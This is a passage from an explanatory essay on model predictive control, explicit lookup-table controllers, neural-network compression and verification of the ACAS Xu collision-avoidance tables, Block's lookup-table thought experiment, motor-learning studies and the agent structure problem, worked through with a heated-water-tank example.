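In model predictive control, the controller uses the model to predict the future as well as to estimate the present. It calculates what various sequences of commands would do and picks the one that minimizes an objective function. It sends only the first command of that sequence, then repeats the process at the next step with a new measurement.

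For the tank and a horizon of N steps, the controller has to find the commands u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

(x(1) − 20)² + (x(2) − 20)² + … + (x(N) − 20)²

subject to

x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + 2 u(k) − d(k), 0 ≤ u(k) ≤ 5,

where x(0) is the present temperature and d(k) is any heat loss that the controller has been told to expect. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, give the general form for linear plants. Their cost also includes charges for large commands and for the state at the end of the plan, and there can be limits on the state as well as on the commands.

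Suppose that the water is at 20 and the horizon is two steps. In the second step, somebody will draw off hot water, and the cold water that replaces it will lower the temperature by 8 degrees. The heater's limit of 5 is too low to make up for this in one step. Some of the candidates are:

| First command | Second command | Predicted temperatures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20, then 18 | 4 |
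| 2.5 | 5 | 21, then 18.8 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 22, then 19.6 | 4.16 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 21, then 16.8 | 11.24 |

A controller that looked only one step ahead would send 2 and then fall short. Looking two steps ahead shows that it is better to warm the water slightly before the draw. A numerical solver finds the minimum directly, without having to try out a list like this one. Here the minimum is at a first command of about 2.49.

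If a new safety rule forbids temperatures above 20.5, the engineer adds x(k) ≤ 20.5 to the problem and doesn't need to redesign anything else. The best first command is then 2.25, which takes the water to the limit.

After sending the first command, the controller discards the rest of the plan. Suppose it sent 2.5, the water is now at 21, and the person who wanted hot water no longer does. The old plan's second command of 5 would heat the water to 26.8, but a new calculation gives 1.6, which brings it back to 20.

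Planning over a limited horizon can lead a controller into states from which it can't keep the system within its limits. *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control* (Winqvist, Venkitaraman and Wahlberg, 2020) uses a system with two state variables, which can stand for the position and velocity of a cart. Both must stay between −5 and 5, and a command can change the velocity by at most 2 per step. If the cart starts at position 0 with velocity 5 and brakes as hard as possible, it reaches position 5 with velocity 3 after one step, which is still within the limits, but position 8 after the next. A controller with a one-step horizon would not detect this until it was too late to prevent it. Engineers can avoid the problem by requiring every plan to end in a set of states from which the controller can always keep within the limits. Karg and Lucia choose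 this set and the penalty on the final state together, so that the loop is stable and each acceptable plan leads to a state where another acceptable plan exists.

The controller has to solve a new optimisation problem at every step, which takes time. According to Karg and Lucia, this is why engineers at first applied the method mostly to slow systems such as chemical processes. Faster solvers have since allowed the method to run on cheap microcontrollers. For small problems, engineers can instead compute the solutions in advance and store them.

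Without limits on the commands or the state, the optimisation may reduce to a simple formula. *Predictive Control* works this out for a model of one step's change in terms of the previous step's change. For the tank with an up-to-date sensor and a target to be reached in one step, the formula is

u(t) = u(t−1) + 0.5 (20 − x(t)) − 0.4 (x(t) − x(t−1)).

This is a PI controller. Its two gains come from the tank's values of 0.8 and 2, but like the simple feedback rule for the up-to-date sensor, it doesn't simulate anything. When the controller must respect limits or allow for future draws, a single formula like this no longer gives the best command in every state.

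### When the model is wrong

Take the insulated tank again, which keeps 0.9 of its warmth in each step, with a controller whose model still has 0.8. The right steady power is now 1 instead of 2. How far the water ends up from its target depends on how the controller uses its measurements:

| Controller, with 0.8 in its model | Sensor | Final temperature, lid off | Final temperature, insulated |
|---|---|---|---|
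| Restarts its prediction from each reading | Three steps late | 17.0 | 28.4 |
| Smith predictor | Three steps late | 19 | 22.2 |
| PI formula from the model | Up to date | 20 | 20 |

The Smith predictor's estimate becomes correct once everything has settled, because the mismatch makes up for the model's error. Its command is still wrong, because the rule that turns the estimate into a command also uses 0.8. The PI formula does better because it keeps changing the command as long as any error remains. If it takes over an insulated tank at 22.2 degrees, the water reaches 20 in one step, dips to about 19.8 and then settles.

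Feedback can therefore hide a bad model when the plant is near its steady state. It helps less with predictions the controller acts on before a measurement can correct them. In the example with the cold-water draw, the controller chose 2.25 because its model predicted a temperature of exactly 20.5, the highest the safety rule allows. In the insulated tank, the same command heats the water to 22.5. The next measurement shows the error, but by then the water is already above the limit.

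The remedy is to correct the model itself. In system identification, an engineer records commands and measurements and finds the coefficients that fit them best. The tank's equation has the form x(t+1) = αx(t) + βu(t). If the insulated tank goes from 20 to 22 with the heater at 2, and then from 22 to 19.8 with the heater off, the second step gives α = 0.9 and the first then gives β = 2. With noisy measurements, the engineer uses many more steps and chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error.

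The data have to contain enough variation. If the tank stays at 20 degrees with the heater at 1, the data fit both α = 0.9, β = 2 and α = 0.8, β = 4. If the first pair is correct, a controller using the second pair and starting from 0 degrees would set the heater to 5 and expect 20 degrees, but the water would reach only 10. A good controller can therefore make its plant harder to identify, because it keeps the temperature and heater setting constant.

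The form of the model also affects how much an engineer has to measure. *Predictive Control* describes dynamic matrix control, an early kind of model predictive control in which the model is a list of numbers giving the effect of one command on each later output. Engineers commonly obtained the list from a simple test on the plant. For the original tank, the list is 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.024 and so on, and takes about 21 entries to fall below one percent of its first value. A controller can use either this list or the equation to predict. But after the tank is insulated, the list should be 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.458 and so on, so every entry except the first needs to change, while only one number in the equation does.

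An adaptive controller does this fitting while it runs. *Development of Embedded Speed Control System for DC Servo Motor* (2019) describes a Smith predictor whose model is updated by recursive least squares, a method that revises the coefficients after each measurement without going back over old data. A similar scheme can estimate the delay, and the two can run together. For a tank in which only α is unknown, the update is

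α_new = α + p x (x_next − αx − 2u) / (1 + p x²)

p_new = p / (1 + p x²),

where p reflects how uncertain the coefficient still is. This is the Kalman filter's cycle of prediction, comparison and correction, applied to a coefficient instead of a temperature.

Suppose the insulated tank is at 20 with the heater at 2, and α starts at 0.8 and p at 0.01. The model predicts 20, but the sensor reads 22. The correction to α is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, so α becomes 0.88, and p falls to 0.002. The controller uses the new α to choose its next command, 0.32, which should bring the water to 20. The water actually reaches 20.44, and α rises to 0.89. Every part of the device that runs the equation, whether to estimate the temperature or to compare commands, uses the updated value from then on.

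Adaptation can only adjust the coefficients that the engineer has provided. Suppose nobody insulated the tank, but its lid is now missing. With the heater at 2, the water goes from 20 to 19 degrees in one step, and adaptation can match this only by lowering α to 0.75. The adapted model is then correct at 20 degrees, but at 10 degrees with the heater off, it predicts 7.5 when the water really falls to 7. If the engineer adds a constant term to the equation, the fit can distinguish a missing lid from a change in insulation, provided that the record includes more than one temperature.

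## What changes when the model is replaced by a lookup table?

If the target, the limits and the expected disturbances stay the same, the problems that a model predictive controller solves at each step differ only in the plant's current state. An engineer can therefore solve them all before installing the controller and store the answers, a method called explicit model predictive control. The engineer needs the plant's equation to calculate the answers, but the installed controller can look them up without it.

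### Solving every problem in advance

A tank can be at infinitely many temperatures, so the engineer can't solve the problem for each one. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* that a finite list of rules is enough if the plant and its limits are linear and the function being minimized is quadratic. The possible states divide into regions, and in each region a single linear rule gives the best command. Where two regions meet, their rules give the same command, so the command changes continuously with the state.

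Take the tank with the cold-water draw again. The controller plans two steps ahead, the heater's limit is 5, and the draw will lower the temperature by 8 degrees in the second step. If x is the present temperature, the best plans are:

| Temperature now | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 13.7 to 26.2 | 10.49 − 0.4x | 5 |
| 26.2 to 28.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 28.1 to 43.75 | 0 | 14 − 0.32x |
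| Above 43.75 | 0 | 0 |

The regions differ in which of the heater's limits apply. Between 13.7 and 26.2 degrees, the second command is at its maximum and the first is at neither limit. The water's temperature is x(1) after one step and 0.8x(1) + 2 after two, so the cost is

(x(1) − 20)² + (0.8x(1) − 18)².

Its derivative is zero when x(1) is about 20.98. Since x(1) = 0.8x + 2u, the first command has to be 10.49 − 0.4x.

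The same reasoning works for larger plants. The derivative of a quadratic cost is linear, so finding the minimum for any given set of active limits means solving linear equations in which the state also appears linearly. The rule changes only along the straight boundaries where a limit starts or stops applying.

The controller sends only the first command, so it needs three rules here instead of five. At 20 degrees it calculates 10.49 − 8 = 2.49, the same value a solver would find online. The two versions give the same commands, apart from rounding, and the explicit controller inherits the model's mistakes. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (2000), an earlier conference paper from the same group, adds that it also inherits all the stability and performance properties of the online controller.

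The stored rules also fix the size of the draw, whereas an online controller could receive a new forecast at any time. To let the table handle new forecasts too, the engineer has to make the draw, d, a second key. For draws of up to 6 degrees, the middle rule is 10 − 0.4x, because the heater can make up for the loss within the second step. For larger draws, it is 8.54 + 0.244d − 0.4x. Each quantity that the online controller could receive while running adds another dimension to the table.

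### How the tables grow

In Karg and Lucia's memory formula, a plant with n state variables and one command needs n + 1 numbers for each boundary and for each distinct rule. The tank has two boundaries and three rules, so it needs 10 numbers, or 40 bytes at four bytes each. Their small example, an oscillator with two state variables and a horizon of one step, has five regions.

Long horizons can make the table too large. In a plan of N steps, each command can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, which gives 3^N combinations. Two steps give nine combinations, and the tank uses five of them. Ten steps give 59,049, and a second heater would raise this to about 3.5 billion. Most combinations never occur, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of limits. For a plant with four state variables, 100,000 rules and as many boundaries would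 take 4 megabytes. Karg and Lucia conclude that explicit control suits only small plants and short horizons.

A table on a grid grows for a different reason: each quantity in the key multiplies the number of entries. For the tank with the late sensor, the key consists of the reading and the last three commands. With 100 levels for the reading and 10 for each command, the table has 100 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 entries. Doubling the levels for all four quantities raises this to 1.6 million. On the original grid, one more step of delay adds another command to the key and multiplies the total by ten.

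Most of the table's 100,000 entries are unnecessary, because they approximate a function that the single neuron from the first section describes exactly with five numbers. That neuron is already an explicit solution with two regions, one where the heater is on and one where it is off.

### When the plant changes

If somebody insulates the tank, the engineer changes one number in the controller that runs the equation, from 0.8 to 0.9. In the grid table, the entry for a completely cold tank remains correct, as do the entries with a command of zero, because an insulated tank needs less heat. Every other entry is wrong. For example, the right command for a reading of 10 and three past commands of 2 falls from 4.05 to 1.84. The engineer has to recompute the whole table from the model and reinstall it.

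The explicit controller for the cold-water draw has far fewer numbers to replace, but they also change together. The rule for its middle region becomes 10 − 0.45x, and that region's boundaries move to 11.1 and 22.2 degrees.

A device that holds only the table can't make this repair by itself. The adaptive controller described earlier could improve every later command by correcting one coefficient. Without a model, the device could at best adjust the entry it had just used. Adjusting 100,000 entries at one a minute would take 69 days, and in normal use the tank would never come near the conditions that most of them cover. Changing the target from 20 degrees to 30 would also require recomputing the table, since the engineer used the target to compute every entry.

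### Speed, running time and checking

Engineers accept these drawbacks because a table requires so little computation on the device. To use an explicit controller, the device finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates one linear rule. Karg and Lucia describe search trees that speed up finding the region. At each branch, the device checks which side of a boundary the state is on and discards the regions on the other side. If the tree is well balanced, searching a thousand regions takes about ten checks and searching a million takes about twenty. However, building the tree can be impractical for large problems.

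The engineer also knows in advance the maximum number of checks a lookup can require. This matters when the controller must produce its output before the next step, because an online solver may need many more iterations in some states than in others.

A lookup table is also easier to check. An engineer can go through a grid table entry by entry. In a table of regions, each linear rule takes its extreme values at the corners of its region, so the engineer only has to check those. The tank's middle rule gives 5 at one end and 0 at the other, so it never exceeds the heater's limits. These checks show what the device will do in each state, but not whether the model was right.

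### Tables of actions, facts and transitions

All the tables so far have stored actions, with a command for each situation. A database stores facts instead. For example, a list of the tidal constituents at a hundred ports gives the size and lag of each constituent but contains no forecast. It becomes useful for prediction when somebody sets a tide predictor with the numbers and turns the shaft.

A table of transitions has a state and an action as its key and the next state as its entry. For the tank, with temperatures in half degrees, it would contain rows such as these:

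| Temperature now | Power | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 13.5 |
| 13.5 | 2 | 15 |

A device can use each result as part of the next key. Starting from 10 degrees, three lookups give 15, close to the 14.88 that the equation gives. The device can also try several sequences of commands and compare where they lead, which it couldn't do with a table of actions. The table is a working model when used this way, even though each entry is separate from the others. If the device only retrieved one entry and reported it, the same table would just be a store of answers.

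Rounding limits how well such a table meets the commuting condition. With the heater fixed at 2, the real water approaches 20 degrees, but the table's prediction stops at 19 because the next value, 19.2, rounds back down to 19. The engineer can reduce this error by using a finer grid or interpolating between entries. A table covering 100 temperatures and 10 heater powers needs only 1,000 entries, but insulating the tank makes nearly all of them wrong, so a model that is easy to run can still be laborious to correct.

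### Replacing the table with a network

A neural network can hold a computed control law in less memory than a large table. Karg and Lucia prove that networks of neurons like the one in the first section can represent any explicit law of this kind exactly. They write the law as the difference of two convex functions, meaning functions whose slope never decreases, and show that a deep network can compute each of them. For the tank with the draw, two neurons are enough:

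u = max(0, 10.49 − 0.4x) − max(0, 5.49 − 0.4x).

The subtracted term removes whatever exceeds the heater's limit of 5.

Deep networks can have many regions for their size. With two state variables and ten neurons per layer, each extra layer adds 110 parameters and multiplies Karg and Lucia's lower bound on the maximum number of regions by at least 25. But each parameter affects many regions, so a small network can't reproduce every control law with that many regions.

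In practice, engineers usually settle for an approximation, training a network on solutions to the optimisation problem for many random states. A small error in the network's output can then break a limit. For example, with the water at 20 degrees and the earlier safety limit of 20.5, a network might output a power of 2.6, which would heat the water to 21.2. Karg and Lucia correct this by sending the nearest command that keeps the next state within a safe set, which in this case is a power of 2.25. The device needs the tank's equation again to find that command.

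They also describe a statistical test that requires no model in the device. If 10,000 random simulated runs all stay within the limits, a standard inequality gives more than 99.9 percent confidence that at least 98 percent of such runs would do so. This guarantee is much weaker than one obtained by checking every entry of a table.

### ACAS Xu: from a model to 45 networks

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, intended for unmanned aircraft, has existed in all these forms. Each second it advises an aircraft either that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how its horizontal logic began as a Markov decision process. This is a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Dynamic programming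 then works backwards from later states to earlier ones and gives every action a score. In its simplest form, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward or penalty for action a in state s, P is the probability of reaching state s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. P is the working model, because a computer can use it to simulate an encounter step by step. The aircraft carries only Q, which contains the results of looking ahead but doesn't give the next state, so a computer can't simulate an encounter from Q alone.

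Scores are still more useful than a bare list of actions because the device can combine them. Suppose the sensors leave two possible positions for the other aircraft, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In the more likely position, turning left scores 0 and turning right scores −1. In the other, turning left scores −10 and turning right scores −2. The weighted totals are −4 for left and −1.4 for right, so the device advises turning right, even though turning left is better in the more likely position. ACAS Xu combines scores this way and can also add up the scores for several intruding aircraft.

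The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores changed smoothly, but it still had 120 million states with five scores each and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues wanted something under 120 megabytes so that it could run on older certified hardware.

Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights, which takes 2.4 megabytes. Training it to reduce the squared error in the scores worked badly, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal scores. The network kept the table's turning advice in only 72 to 74 percent of cases. Increasing the penalty for errors that could rank the wrong action first raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. The network disagreed with the table in about 2 percent of all states, compared with more than 6 percent for decision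 trees of up to 100 megabytes.

The network took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 parts, according to the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. Only one network runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, however, the first set of small networks allowed more near collisions than the table, 1.85 per 10,000 against 1.47.

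One cause was a penalty that made some scores jump. It discouraged the system from ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the device calculate it separately. This put a small working model back into the device, which worked out how close the aircraft would come if both flew straight on. After this change and another to the training, near collisions fell to 1.45 per 10,000.

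That is only about two per million fewer than with the table, and the system reversed its advice in 3.1 percent of encounters instead of 2.7. Still, a network that sometimes disagrees with its table needn't be less safe. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network can do better between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry.

### Proving things about the networks

Simulations can't cover every state. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a way to prove properties of such networks and tested it on prototype ACAS Xu networks. Each neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero. If we knew which neurons did which, the network would be linear, and we could use standard methods to search for an input that breaks a given rule. But each of these networks has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* extends a standard method for linear problems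 so that it seldom has to split a neuron into its two cases, and if the method finds no input that breaks the rule, none exists.

The ten original properties give 186 questions when researchers check the first four on all 45 networks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. The leading tools calculate bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs, and divide the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose.

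Larger networks remain difficult to verify. Of 60 questions about image classifiers, chosen to include hard cases, the best tool settled 38. The tools can also be wrong, and three lost points on the ACAS Xu questions for incorrect or unsupported answers. Some researchers therefore want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs, with the ACAS Xu networks among its examples.

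A property proved for a network may not hold for the table the network approximates. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten properties on the tables and found that several that *Reluplex* had proved for some of the networks were false for the tables. Boniol and colleagues ask whether correct behaviour should be defined by the table or by the properties engineers expect of it.

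They also compared five of the public networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states that need no manoeuvre, but in 57 to 70 percent of those that do. These figures are much worse than Julian and colleagues' own. The tables may come from a different version of the system, since they have about 450 million states instead of 120 million, and ten values for the vertical time instead of the networks' nine.

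### Smaller tables without errors

Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by turning each table into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the state. Identical parts of the chart appear only once, so large areas with the same advice take up little space. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the questions. For one table, a better order reduced it from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000.

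Each of the five tables takes 944 megabytes, while its diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. Much of the reduction in size comes from leaving out the scores. Boniol and colleagues consider about 94 megabytes a fair table size for comparison, and the diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller than that. The diagrams give the same advice as the tables at every grid point, but without scores they can't handle several intruders at once.

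On a desktop computer, the original table took an average of 123 microseconds to return an answer, while the networks took 1.6 microseconds and the diagram took 0.45. A table's speed therefore depends on its size, and the small onboard computers in the study couldn't load the original tables.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep the network and add a table of its errors. The device looks up the current state in this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. This makes any network exact on the grid, but a less accurate network needs a larger table. The study uses two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The network for turns is right at 99.65 percent of grid points, and the system takes 4.76 mebibytes with its error table (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte). The network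 for climbs and descents is right at 97.77 percent of grid points, and that system takes 222.83 mebibytes with its table.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gibibytes or more that the full ACAS Xu table would need. This exaggerates the method's savings, because the simplified systems have only about 2 million and 36 million grid points. A plain list of the right advice, with one byte per point, would take roughly 2 and 35 mebibytes, less than the networks and their corrections combined. The larger system uses most of its memory to store the exceptions in an inefficient format, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simpler one would reduce the system's total to about 20 mebibytes.

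They argue that checking every grid point would meet several of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposed requirements for machine learning in aircraft. The agency published a second version of its guidance in 2024, and a third was open for consultation when they wrote. But their guarantee covers only agreement with the table at the grid points, and the device rounds every state in between to the nearest grid point. If the original probabilistic model assumed turns that a particular drone can't make, an exact copy of the table will give the same bad advice.

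## Can behaviour alone show whether a system uses a model or a table?

Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams give the same advice at every grid point as the ACAS Xu tables they compress, so a pilot who saw only that advice couldn't tell which was on board. Likewise, an engineer can record the commands that any controller with a model gives in a finite set of situations and store them in a table, which will then behave identically in those situations.

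If the controller has a memory, the table must be larger, but it can still reproduce the controller's behaviour, including learning. When the insulated tank went from 20 to 22 degrees with the heater at 2, the adaptive controller corrected its coefficient and sent a command of 0.32. A table could have a row for that sequence, with 0.32 as the entry. The device would then appear to have discovered the insulation, although the engineer had worked out the command beforehand.

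### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a table of this kind to argue that intelligence is more than a capacity for certain behaviour. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To avoid relying on the judge's skill, he considers a stricter definition, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

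Only a finite number of conversations can take place in an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one at random and types its fourth, and so on.

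This machine meets the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it before the conversation began. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. Unlike a person answering over a radio, though, the programmers never hear the judge's questions.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He rules out only one way of producing it, so Martians with a very different psychology could still be intelligent. For a controller, the argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is. A table of commands can match a model's behaviour because somebody used the model earlier to work out the commands.

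### Size and origin

Block argues that his machine refutes the definition he is attacking even if nobody could build it, because a counterexample only has to be possible. By his own rough estimate, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also suggests storing the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each remark. On the same figures, only the judge's 50 sentences would then branch, which still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ paths. Block accepts that savings like this only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

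Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid exponential growth in search. The definition could therefore also require a system to reply sensibly without exponentially growing resources. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. An engineer can accept that and still check the size of a controller's memory, which is usually easy to find out. A small memory is good evidence against a very large table, but it isn't evidence from behaviour alone.

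Block points out that his strings could logically exist without any programmers. In practice, a table's correct commands come from somebody's model or from experience with the plant. If a tester knows which situations the makers and the training covered, and picks one outside them, a plain table shouldn't have the correct command.

Block considers a similar test, in which the judge asks about recent events. He replies that an intelligent castaway would fail it too, and that the programmers could keep the machine up to date. Both replies also apply to control. A controller that runs the tank's equation with a fixed value of 0.8 fails after somebody insulates the tank, just as a table does. A table could pass if its makers had replaced it before the test with one for the insulated tank.

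### Testing the tank's controller

Suppose a device for the tank with the late sensor has learned only from periods of constant heater power. A tester gives it a reading of 10 after powers of 0, 2 and 4, from oldest to newest, and then the same reading after powers of 4, 2 and 0. The tank's equation gives a command of 3.47 in the first case and 4.62 in the second. A plain table has no row for either case. A table that uses the nearest row would send 4.05 both times, because its nearest row is the one for three powers of 2.

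A device that gets both right isn't just retrieving the nearest row, but it might be interpolating, or blending several stored answers. If its training had also varied each power separately, it could get exactly the right commands by adding the separate effects, because the correct rule is a weighted sum as long as the heater is within its limits.

A test for interpolation needs a case in which blending table rows gives the wrong answer. With a reading of 20, the right command is 2 if the last three heater powers were all 2, and 0 if they were all 4. If they were all 3, blending those two rows gives 1, but the equation gives 0.05, because the command reaches the heater's lower limit at powers just above 3. A device that sends 0.05 isn't blending those two rows, but it could still be blending rows that are closer together.

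If the device can learn, changing the plant tests whether it applies a correction learned at one temperature to others. Suppose the device controls the insulated tank, with an up-to-date sensor, until its commands near 20 degrees are right, and a tester then refills the tank with water at 10 degrees. The right command is now 5.5. An adaptive controller that has corrected its coefficient to 0.9 sends this immediately, while a table that has corrected only the entries it used would still send the old command of 6. A device that sends 5.5 is therefore not correcting one entry at a time, but it might have switched to a second table for insulated tanks. The tester can make that less likely by choosing the amount of insulation at random.

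Limiting the training data also helps. Two steps at suitable temperatures and powers are enough to find both coefficients in the tank's equation, while a 1,000-entry transition table needs at least 1,000 observations if it has to learn each entry separately. A device that predicts well across the whole range after two steps can't have filled such a table from those observations alone. It must have started with either the form of the equation or some other prior information, such as a stock of tables to choose from.

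### Learning to move against a force

Experimenters have used tests like these on people. *Learning Dynamics of Reaching* (Shadmehr, Donchin and colleagues, 2005) describes a standard experiment, in which a person holds the handle of a robot and reaches for targets. With the robot's motors off, the hand moves in a straight line. The motors then push the hand with a force that depends on its velocity. This bends the path at first, but with practice the path becomes nearly straight again.

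In occasional "catch trials", the experimenter removes the force without warning. A practised person's hand then veers in roughly a mirror image of the early errors. Stiffening the arm alone wouldn't produce this after-effect, so the practised person's motor commands must include a prediction of the robot's force.

The prediction could still come from rote memory. Shadmehr and colleagues compare such memory to a tape for each direction of movement, which replays the forces from earlier reaches moment by moment. Conditt, Gandolfo and Mussa-Ivaldi (1997), in *The Motor System Does Not Learn the Dynamics of the Arm*, tested this explanation against the hypothesis that people learn which force goes with each position and velocity of the arm. Either kind of learning would straighten the practised reaches, so the test had to use a movement people hadn't practised.

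One group practised reaching in a force field, in eight directions 45 degrees apart, and then drew circles in the same field. A second group practised the circles directly. *Generalization in Adaptation to Stable and Unstable Dynamics* reports that the two groups coped with the force about equally well and had similar after-effects. The paper also reproduces the transfer from reaching to drawing circles in a simulation.

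This is strong evidence against the tape, because a recording of short, straight reaches would be of little use in a longer, curved movement. Conditt and colleagues concluded that people learn the structure of the force field. But a lookup table could store the association they describe, between the states the arm has visited and the forces it met there, if its keys were positions and velocities instead of times. The circles passed through the same regions of the field as the reaches, and at every point on a circle the hand was moving within 22.5 degrees of a practised direction, so interpolation could have filled the gaps.

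Conditt and Mussa-Ivaldi (1999), in *Central representation of time during motor learning*, trained people on reaches with a force that depended on the time since the movement began. If a person reaches in the same way each time, every moment of the reach has its own position and velocity, so practice alone doesn't reveal whether the person has learned to associate the force with time or with the arm's state. The test movements were again circles. Shadmehr and colleagues report that people still associated the force with the arm's state and didn't learn its dependence on time.

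A later experiment limits this conclusion. In *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements* (2010), Levy, Pressman and colleagues used a force that lagged 50 milliseconds behind the hand's velocity. People adapted to it, and in catch trials their after-effects came later than those of a group trained without the lag. The prediction can therefore depend on what the arm was doing slightly earlier, just as the command for the tank with the late sensor depends on earlier powers.

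Some evidence also suggests that people interpolate. Rezazadeh and Berniker (2019), in *Force field generalization and the internal representation of motor learning*, trained eight groups, each in a different direction, and tested each group in the other seven. Learning transferred only to nearby directions, and more to one side than the other. This fits local storage better than a single equation for the field, though training in one direction wouldn't give a learner enough data to find such an equation. Speed provides a better test, because when a field's force is proportional to velocity, an equation learned from slow movements also covers fast ones. People who had practised 15-centimetre reaches produced less force on 30-centimetre reaches than full transfer would require. Their force was appropriate only while they moved at speeds they had practised.

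Learning can transfer much further when the arm's posture changes. Shadmehr and colleagues describe a force field that helps movements along one line and resists movements at right angles to it. People who had practised in this field did worse in the reversed field, where the two lines swap, than people with no practice. But when the experimenters moved the practised arm to a new position by turning the shoulder 90 degrees, people did well in the reversed field there. Their learning seems to have turned with the shoulder. This counts against a table indexed by the hand's position and velocity in the room, but not against one indexed by joint motions.

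### From good performance to inner structure

Researchers in agent foundations, who look for a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, ask more generally whether a system that reliably steers its surroundings towards certain outcomes has the internal parts of an agent. According to the wiki page *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post on the idea in 2019. It became better known after John Wentworth set out his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for it.

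Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, treats an agent as having a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing between those results. Model predictive control has all three explicitly, with an equation as the model, a solver as the planning module and an objective function as the representation of values. Altair proposes to run many policies in many environments, keep the ones that perform well, and ask how much of this structure they must have.

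The environments have to be varied enough that a simple rule won't succeed. In a maze without loops, following the left wall always leads to the exit, without any plan. But even in demanding environments, a lookup table could reproduce any successful policy. Altair suggests excluding tables by limiting program length, since their size grows exponentially with time. The limit has to be high enough to allow an actual agent's program. Another option is to add environments that a finite table has no rows for.

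Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least agent structure a program could have, based on its length, running time and performance. In 2024 this wasn't even a conjecture, because Altair had yet to define most of the terms, including the amount of structure. Altair would be just as excited by a proof that a policy with no agent structure can perform well across many environments.

Alfred Harwood, who worked with Altair on the problem, has since derived a much weaker result about tables alone. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out that a program that calculates a function stays the same length however many inputs somebody tests, while a table has to grow. Suppose a table stores its inputs and outputs as m coded items, and the i-th distinct item appears nᵢ times. For the code to be readable without separators, the lengths lᵢ of the code words have to satisfy

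Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

The total length is smallest when lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so the table takes up at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.

Harwood's example is a million-bit program that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the tested inputs and outputs are different, a table would exceed a million bits at about 63,000 items. Each correct answer adds two items, an input and an output, so around 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. Harwood advises testers to choose inputs that should give varied outputs, because a table can store repeated outputs in less space.

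The formula counts space for storing the inputs, which a grid table doesn't need because each entry's place in memory identifies its input. If the 100,000-entry table for the tank with the late sensor uses 64 different commands equally often, the formula gives a minimum of about 2.5 million bits, but storing the commands takes only 600,000. A tester who applied the formula to a device with a million bits of memory would wrongly conclude that it couldn't hold this table.

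A program that is too short to be a table may still have no working model. The single neuron for the tank with the late sensor uses five numbers to cover every case, so it would easily pass Harwood's test. But an engineer couldn't run any part of it to predict what the tank will do next.

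## Does good control require an internal model?

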